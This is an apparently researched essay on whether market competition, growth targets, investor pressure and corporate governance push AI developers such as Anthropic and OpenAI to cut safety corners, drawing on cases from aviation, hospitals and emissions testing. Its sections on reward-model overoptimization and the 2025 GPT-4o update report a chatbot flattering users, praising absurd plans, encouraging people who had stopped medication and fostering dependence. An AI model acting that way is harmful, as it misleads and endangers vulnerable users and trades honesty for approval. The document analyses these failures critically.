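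As predicted, Hill and Stein (2025) found that scientists worked faster on the protein structures with the greatest potential and completed them at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was a cause and that promising proteins weren't simply harder to study. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. Other scientists could see the quality scores, but being first was still rewarded.

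Customers sometimes want lower standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, while the pollution from a faulty car mostly harmed other people. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study compares existing garages, so differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. But garages did lose customers after failing their cars, which shows how competition could lead a garage to be lenient.

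Credit-rating agencies face a similar temptation, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no such effect after accounting for differences between industries, so the evidence from credit ratings is weaker than the evidence from emissions tests.

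### When competition saved lives

The best evidence that competition can reward safety comes from English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service began letting patients choose among several hospitals for planned treatment. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they couldn't attract patients by charging less.

Two studies compared hospitals with many competitors nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that the death rate after heart attacks fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) estimated that a 10% fall in market concentration reduced that death rate by about 3%, without raising costs.

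Critics objected that heart attack patients travel by ambulance and don't choose their hospital. The economists used heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall, because they expected a hospital competing for planned operations to improve its management everywhere. The comparison is reasonable, but it holds only if nothing else improved faster in competitive areas at the same time.

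Competition between hospitals had the opposite effect in England in the 1990s. Hospitals then negotiated prices with local health authorities and some family doctors, who could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals with more competitors shortened their waiting times, but more of their heart attack patients died. Hospitals appear to have focused on waiting times because buyers could see them, and neglected the care that affected death rates.

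Fixing the price isn't enough to make competition safe. New York also restricted what garages could charge for an emissions test. In both cases, businesses that couldn't compete on price competed to give customers what they wanted, which was good care for patients but a passing result for drivers.

### Earnings targets and debt

A company can also neglect safety because it needs money, even when it has no close rival. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records from American workplaces with analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. When a company just met or narrowly beat its forecast, about one employee in 24 was injured or fell ill because of work during the year, compared with about one in 27 otherwise, a difference of roughly 12%.

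Companies that narrowly met their forecasts had also given employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily reduce. Narrowly meeting a forecast was less strongly linked to injuries where unions were stronger or where a company's insurance premiums rose more after injury claims. This suggests that managers protect workers better when injuries cost the company more. The study can't show what any manager was thinking, but general business conditions don't easily explain the difference between companies that narrowly met a forecast and those that missed it.

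Debt may have a similar effect on products. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt were more likely to recall products and tended to have more serious recalls. A company in debt has to make interest payments now, and it may save money on quality control to do so because the resulting problems may not appear for years. Badly run companies may also both borrow more and make worse products, which could explain part of the association.

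Compute commitments put similar pressure on AI developers, but injuries and recalls are only indirect evidence about AI. Neither study measured how financial pressure affects a company's preparation for a very rare disaster.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a company can take a dangerous shortcut even when a disaster would cost it billions. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken many years to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought its new aircraft from Boeing, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

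The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the aircraft's nose more likely to rise. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down in normal flight.

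Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots didn't know the software existed.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed another 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020.

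Investigators for a US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put heavy pressure on Boeing's costs and schedule. They also criticised the FAA for leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing accepted responsibility for two of its pilots deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. The discount promised to Southwest would have come to $200 million on an order of 200 aircraft, about 1% of that sum, so caution would have been cheaper. But a large penalty can't make a company careful about a risk it doesn't recognise. Boeing's managers had underestimated the danger, so a crash seemed unlikely to them, while the cost of a delay was immediate and certain.

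*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, argues that cutting corners is often competitive. Its examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing. It notes that both are still giants of their industries and doubts that they have become less competitive. But Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that Boeing did become less competitive. Airlines couldn't easily switch, because they would have had to wait years for an Airbus and retrain their pilots, so Boeing survived a failure that might have ruined a company with more rivals.

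The 737 MAX shows how competition can override strong financial reasons for caution when buyers can't see a fault and the regulator relies on the manufacturer to find it. This isn't evidence that competition usually makes aircraft dangerous, since air travel became much safer over the decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed.

### Which AI harms do customers have a reason to prevent?

Competition improved safety most when buyers could judge quality, would suffer from poor quality themselves and weren't choosing mainly by price. English hospitals after 2006 came close to meeting all three conditions. The protein studies suggest a fourth condition, that the reward for coming first shouldn't be large enough to make up for poor work.

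AI harms differ widely on the first two:

| Harm | Can the buyer notice it? | Who suffers? | Customers' likely pressure for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or faulty code in a company's own work | Often, through tests and daily use | Mainly the buyer | Strong |
| An AI agent that deletes or leaks a company's files | Usually only afterwards | The buyer and its clients | Fairly strong |
| A chatbot that flatters users or encourages dependence | Rarely, and some users enjoy it | The user and their family | Weak, and sometimes towards more harm |
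| Fraud, or sexual images of real people | Yes, but the user wants the result | Other people | Weak, and from some users towards fewer safeguards |
| A disaster caused by an engineered disease or loss of control over AI | Not before it happens | Almost everyone | Very weak |

The table is a judgement based on who bears the harm, not a measurement of what customers pay. The first two rows show why Amodei can truthfully say that safety helps Anthropic sell its models. The fourth row resembles emissions testing, because a developer that refuses a harmful request may lose the user to a less strict rival. In the last row, a customer would be harmed along with everyone else, but choosing a safer supplier would barely reduce the danger while other people kept using the riskier one.

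Price also affects whether competition rewards safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of producing a given level of AI capability was falling by about a factor of four each year. A company that needs a model only for simple tasks may therefore choose the cheapest one that works, and a developer that runs extra safety filters has higher costs to recover. Customers who give an AI system access to their bank accounts or medical records have more reason to pay for a careful supplier, but mostly for precautions that protect them.

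## How do growth targets affect decisions about safety?

An AI developer has to order computing power long before it knows how much its customers will want. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its income is much less certain, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut back at any time.

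Anthropic told investors that it must win customers and increase revenue rapidly to pay for its compute commitments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

### How a contract becomes a release date

New models bring in much of the growth. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). Without those models, Anthropic would still have earned some of that revenue, because many customers would have kept paying for the old ones. But old models quickly lose value. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, or about 14% a month. At that rate, a developer without new models would have to process about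 a sixth more text each month to keep its revenue steady.

Developers have to assume when each new model will be released to forecast revenue, so a growth target can become a release deadline. For example, a developer might budget for a model to go on sale on 1 March and bring in an extra $2 billion a month. Suppose that in February the testers ask for three more weeks because the model sometimes behaves in ways they can't explain. The finance team can estimate that waiting would cost about $1.4 billion, but the testers can't say what, if anything, it would prevent. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting the forecast has a personal reason to release the model on time.

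Anthropic acknowledged part of the conflict between growth and safety in its prospectus. It warned that rivals with looser safety rules might improve their models faster, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Even so, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, The Indian Express reported.

### What a delay would cost Anthropic

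In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Tech Portal reported that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, and that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months.

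Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. The reported figures imply that it spent about $9.8 billion on computing in the third quarter and $7.7 billion on everything else, including a one-off charge of $2 billion that used no cash. If revenue and these other costs stayed at their third-quarter level for a year, the accounts would look roughly like this:

| A year without growth | Billions of dollars |
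|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 |
| Compute commitments due | −69.8 |
| Other operating costs, without the one-off charge | −22.8 |
| Shortfall | −24.8 |

The shortfall is less than a fifth of Anthropic's cash. The estimate is rough, partly because companies pay some staff costs in shares, but it suggests that Anthropic could go a year without growth and still pay its bills. Anthropic has also raised more money since September. The Tech Portal put the proceeds of the share listing and the accompanying private sale at $107.3 billion, which would bring the total to about $239 billion before fees.

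Delaying a new model by one month would cost Anthropic far less than a year without growth. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 13.6% a month. At that rate, it would reach $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. If the delay stopped all growth for one month, revenue would be about $21.9 billion, or $3 billion less. The shortfall would be smaller if customers kept finding new uses for existing models, and larger if some of them moved to a rival and stayed there.

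The later payments are harder to cover. About $826 billion falls due after the first year, and some contracts run for a decade. Spread evenly over nine years, that would be $92 billion a year. To cover that and its other current costs, Anthropic would need revenue about 70% above the third-quarter pace. At 47% growth a quarter, it could get there quickly, but growth had already slowed to that rate from 145% the quarter before. Anthropic also plans to spend at least $145 billion on chips from Google and AMD, on top of the $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

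Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing services from SpaceX, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Its $110 billion contract with Amazon lasts until 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic has warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements, NDTV Profit reported.

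A shortage of computing power has been a more immediate problem than idle capacity. Customers wanted more computing power in the third quarter than Anthropic had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. During a shortage, delaying a model costs less because customers of the existing models will pay to use the spare chips. However, it also costs more to use those chips for safety filters or experiments.

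The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June and still had most of it. The company can therefore afford a delay of weeks or months, though it would still be expensive. But thezvi reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, fear of losing ground to rivals limits Anthropic's caution more than its expenses do.

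### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI is private, so most of its figures come from leaked documents or unnamed sources and are less reliable than Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the revenue figure to a person familiar with the matter. The operating loss figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the computing and cash figures come from CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

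| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Future computing costs | $895.4 billion in commitments | $856 billion in forecast spending by the end of 2030 |
| Cash | $131.8 billion in September, before the listing | $122 billion raised in March, likely to run out by 2028 |

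The companies calculate revenue differently, and forecasts are easier to change than contracts. Still, OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, so it depends more on investors who expect growth.

OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue (recent revenue converted to a yearly rate) would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers (2026). At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, and the company's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported. OpenAI nevertheless expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its 2026 revenue, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A target that far above current sales gives managers a strong reason to look for anything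 that increases use.

### Goodhart's law

How much people use a product is a reasonable measure of it as long as they use it because it helps them. Charles Goodhart noticed the problem with such measures in the 1970s, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. The amount of money in circulation had moved fairly predictably with other parts of the economy, so governments tried to control the economy by setting targets for it. The relationship then broke down because banks and borrowers changed their behaviour in response.

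Training an AI model to score well on a measure can also make it worse at what the measure is meant to track. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In the experiment, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a chatbot to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then often fell, because the process had begun to favour answers that the smaller models rated highly by mistake.

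Optimizing answers for an imperfect measure improves them at first, but too much optimization undoes the improvement. In one method, the chatbot writes many answers and the imitator picks the best. The large model's score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, α is the early benefit of selection and β is how fast the imitator's mistakes reduce that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, then falls to 1.6 when d is 8 and to zero when d is 10.

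People's own ratings can mislead too, because they can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its most widely used product because of sycophancy.

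### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, roughly 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them with the GPT-4o model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

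OpenAI had added a reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

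Giving users' ratings more weight could cause flattery to score higher than honesty, even if nobody decided to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.69. At 40% the two answers tie, and at 50% the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70.

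Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it despite their concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

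Employees gave a less forgiving account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, two reporters for The New York Times. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), they reported that users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the users' response ahead of the testers' doubts.

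By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By then, the update had already reached people all over the world. The company said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good.

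The episode is unusually strong evidence for the effect of growth measures because the company published its reasons for the decision. It doesn't show that a revenue target caused the release, because a team with no financial pressure could also have mistaken users' approval for quality.

### User targets and the "code red"

OpenAI kept pursuing user growth after the withdrawal. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

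OpenAI had also wanted a billion weekly users by then, but it reached about 910 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The article reported that GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August, allegedly caused the shortfall, and that growth recovered after OpenAI released "warmer" versions. Some users had missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, and can still tell a user that a plan is dangerous. But if friendliness brings users back and disagreement doesn't, a team with a daily-user target has a reason to let its chatbot drift from warmth into sycophancy.

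In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, a strong competing model. He told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalized, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). Teams held daily calls, and OpenAI put off new sources of income to keep its users, pausing work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse.

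The code red is weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety spending, because none of the paused projects in that report was a safety project and a more reliable chatbot can also be safer. More worrying, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's memo called for better use of user signals to improve ChatGPT. User ratings were among the signals that had gone wrong in April, though OpenAI may have learned to use them more carefully by the time of the memo.

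### Harm to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 participants to test how flattery from chatbots affects people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. User ratings and repeat visits would therefore have favoured the version that gave worse advice. The experiments measured attitudes soon after a conversation, so they can't show lasting damage.

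OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill without it and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI said an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations.

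Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters looked for such cases, so the number is weak evidence of how common they are.

Families have also sued OpenAI. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that the company had designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the case concerns the design of GPT-4o more generally. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over deaths by suicide. These are allegations, and a court would have to separate the chatbot's influence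 from everything else in each person's life, as in a case about social media.

### How the source of revenue changes the incentive

ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so a company can overvalue users' approval even when it doesn't sell ads. But it still matters who pays and for what, because each way of charging makes some harms expensive for the seller and others profitable.

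| Source of revenue | What brings in more | Harm the seller has a reason to prevent | Harm it has a reason to tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | More people who keep paying | Failures that make people cancel | Flattery and emotional dependence |
| Advertising | More users, who send more messages | Content that advertisers don't want near their names | Overuse, loss of privacy and biased recommendations |
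| Paid usage by businesses | More work for the model to do | Errors and leaks that cost the customer money | Harm to outsiders and misuse by paying customers |

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten questions a month or a thousand, while the developer pays for the computing power each question uses. The developer therefore has a reason to make subscribers reluctant to cancel, but no direct reason to keep them talking longer. If a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If emotional attachment to the chatbot lowers cancellations to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500. Better answers could have the same effect, and the developer couldn't tell from its accounts which of the two had kept the customer.

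Most ChatGPT users don't pay. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of the weekly total. Someone who sends hundreds of free messages a week only costs OpenAI money unless they later subscribe. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from that person and gives it the same incentive that Facebook and YouTube had, because the heaviest users, who may include the most dependent, become the most valuable.

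OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026 and promised that advertisers wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers and that it wouldn't optimize for time spent in the app. Keeping those promises could become expensive if advertising becomes a large share of revenue, but PYMNTS reported that the results so far were unclear. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of advertising, which costs it less than it would cost OpenAI because so much of Anthropic's income comes from businesses.

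Businesses that pay for usage want reliable work and have little reason to want a chatbot that flatters their staff. But a developer paid by the amount of text it processes earns more from long answers than from short ones, and it earns as much from a fraudster as from a bank that uses the same amount of text.

Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, so the sum isn't a measure of dangerous use. Anthropic keeps earning money from customers under investigation until it restricts or blocks their access, which gives it a financial reason to investigate slowly. The company expects the share to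 fall as it strengthens enforcement, but told investors that it couldn't be sure how much revenue and growth it would lose as a result.

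## What do shareholders expect, and can a company's legal structure resist them?

Anthropic gives up revenue when it blocks customers who break its rules, and it would give up far more if it held back a new model. Its shareholders bear much of that cost. Company law determines whether directors may impose that cost on them, but shareholders can also pressure a company without going to court.

### What directors owe shareholders

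Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts set much of the law on directors' duties. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, and they mustn't put their own interests ahead of the company's. In an ordinary company they must also aim to benefit shareholders. The founders of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, openly put its users ahead of profit and adopted a takeover defence to protect that policy. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down the defence. He held that directors of a for-profit company can't follow a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders.

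In practice, directors have a lot of freedom. Under the business-judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. In 1968, for example, an Illinois court declined to intervene when a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood.

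A board that delayed an AI model for two months of testing would have a much stronger defence. It could say a dangerous release might bring lawsuits and drive customers away, so a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose. An ordinary company would have more trouble if its directors admitted they were giving up profit to protect outsiders and that shareholders would not benefit even in the long run.

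Shareholders can also sue directors for doing too little about safety. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because no board committee had been responsible for safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. But shareholders usually have to show that directors made no real effort to monitor a central risk. A board that reads regular safety reports and knowingly accepts a large risk has probably met its duty. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

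### What a public benefit corporation changes

In 2013 Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. The three lawyers helped to design the company's structure.

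The directors of a public benefit corporation can accept a cost for the sake of outsiders without pretending that shareholders will eventually profit. They may also sell the company for less to a buyer they consider safer, whereas the directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price once they have decided to sell control.

The law allows a board to be cautious but barely requires it. A court will accept a board's decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Two boards could therefore read the same worrying test results, and one could release the model while the other waited, without either breaking the law.

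Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Someone harmed by the company's product may have other legal claims, but can't bring this one. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's offering, 2% would have been about $30 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, which is about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

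The stock market listing therefore made it much easier for a shareholder to sue Anthropic for neglecting its purpose, and also easier to sue it for neglecting its shareholders. Such cases have been very rare, so it isn't clear how strictly judges would apply the law.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Anthropic sold 1.103 billion new shares in its offering, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). Prospective buyers had estimated its value at up to $2 trillion in early October, but some discussions in November centred on $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, the same shares would have raised about $15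 billion less.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some investors to value its shares at a discount. If so, the company's legal form reduces the money it raises whenever it sells shares, even if it never sacrifices profit for safety. The strong demand on the first day suggests that any discount was modest, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same business.

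A private company has no daily share price, but it must persuade investors to fund it at each round. They can refuse or set conditions first. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it can't ignore investors for long.

Employees who own shares also lose money when the price falls. A researcher with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper if delaying a model lowered the price by 10%. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of staff who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company was then worth $61.5 billion, about 4% of its valuation at the listing. Wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who no longer needs a salary can afford to resign in protest.

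Finally, shareholders may be able to replace the people in charge. If a bidder thinks an ordinary company spends too much on safety, it can buy most of the shares, elect new directors and cut the spending. Existing shareholders can also vote directors out, and the new board can dismiss the chief executive. Executives who fear being replaced may cut costs before anyone makes a bid.

### Who votes at Anthropic

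Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, on 1 June. It published a version on 26 October. The company has five classes of shares and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Financial Express described what each class can do:

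| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, or 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, with a few legal exceptions | Yes |
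| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only | No |

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, Financial Express reported. If all seven agree, the Class F share and their ordinary shares give them about 61% of the general vote. Together they own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

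The prospectus warned that this arrangement could hinder an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic can also issue new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

Founders can lose their place in the group if they leave Anthropic, sell too many shares or are removed for misconduct or another serious cause. The special share begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year. KSL noted that companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers.

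### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, has the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. The founders and other ordinary shareholders elect the remaining three, who at the listing were to be Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a person the company hadn't yet named. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, but it can choose directors who would. It could do so even if every founder and investor objected, provided that nobody could overrule it.

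Morley and colleagues described the trust as Anthropic set it up in 2023. Its five trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They could ask for information, but Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. The company and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes could enforce the trust in court, but the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, could not.

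In practice, the trust has been slow to use its full power. In early October 2026, its appointees held three of the six occupied board seats because one of the trust's seats was empty. The chief executive could break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Until the trust filled the empty seat, its appointees couldn't be sure of winning a vote against the other directors.

The trustees' expertise may also matter. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought their expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. thezvi likewise considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers or appoint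 directors with technical knowledge. Otherwise, they would depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them when a model was dangerous.

### How the trust can be overruled

The 2023 rules allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders and said the required majority would grow over time. A legal paper discussed in Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, but singled out investors' power to end the trust.

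loops found no such power in the company's charter shortly before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how large a majority was necessary.

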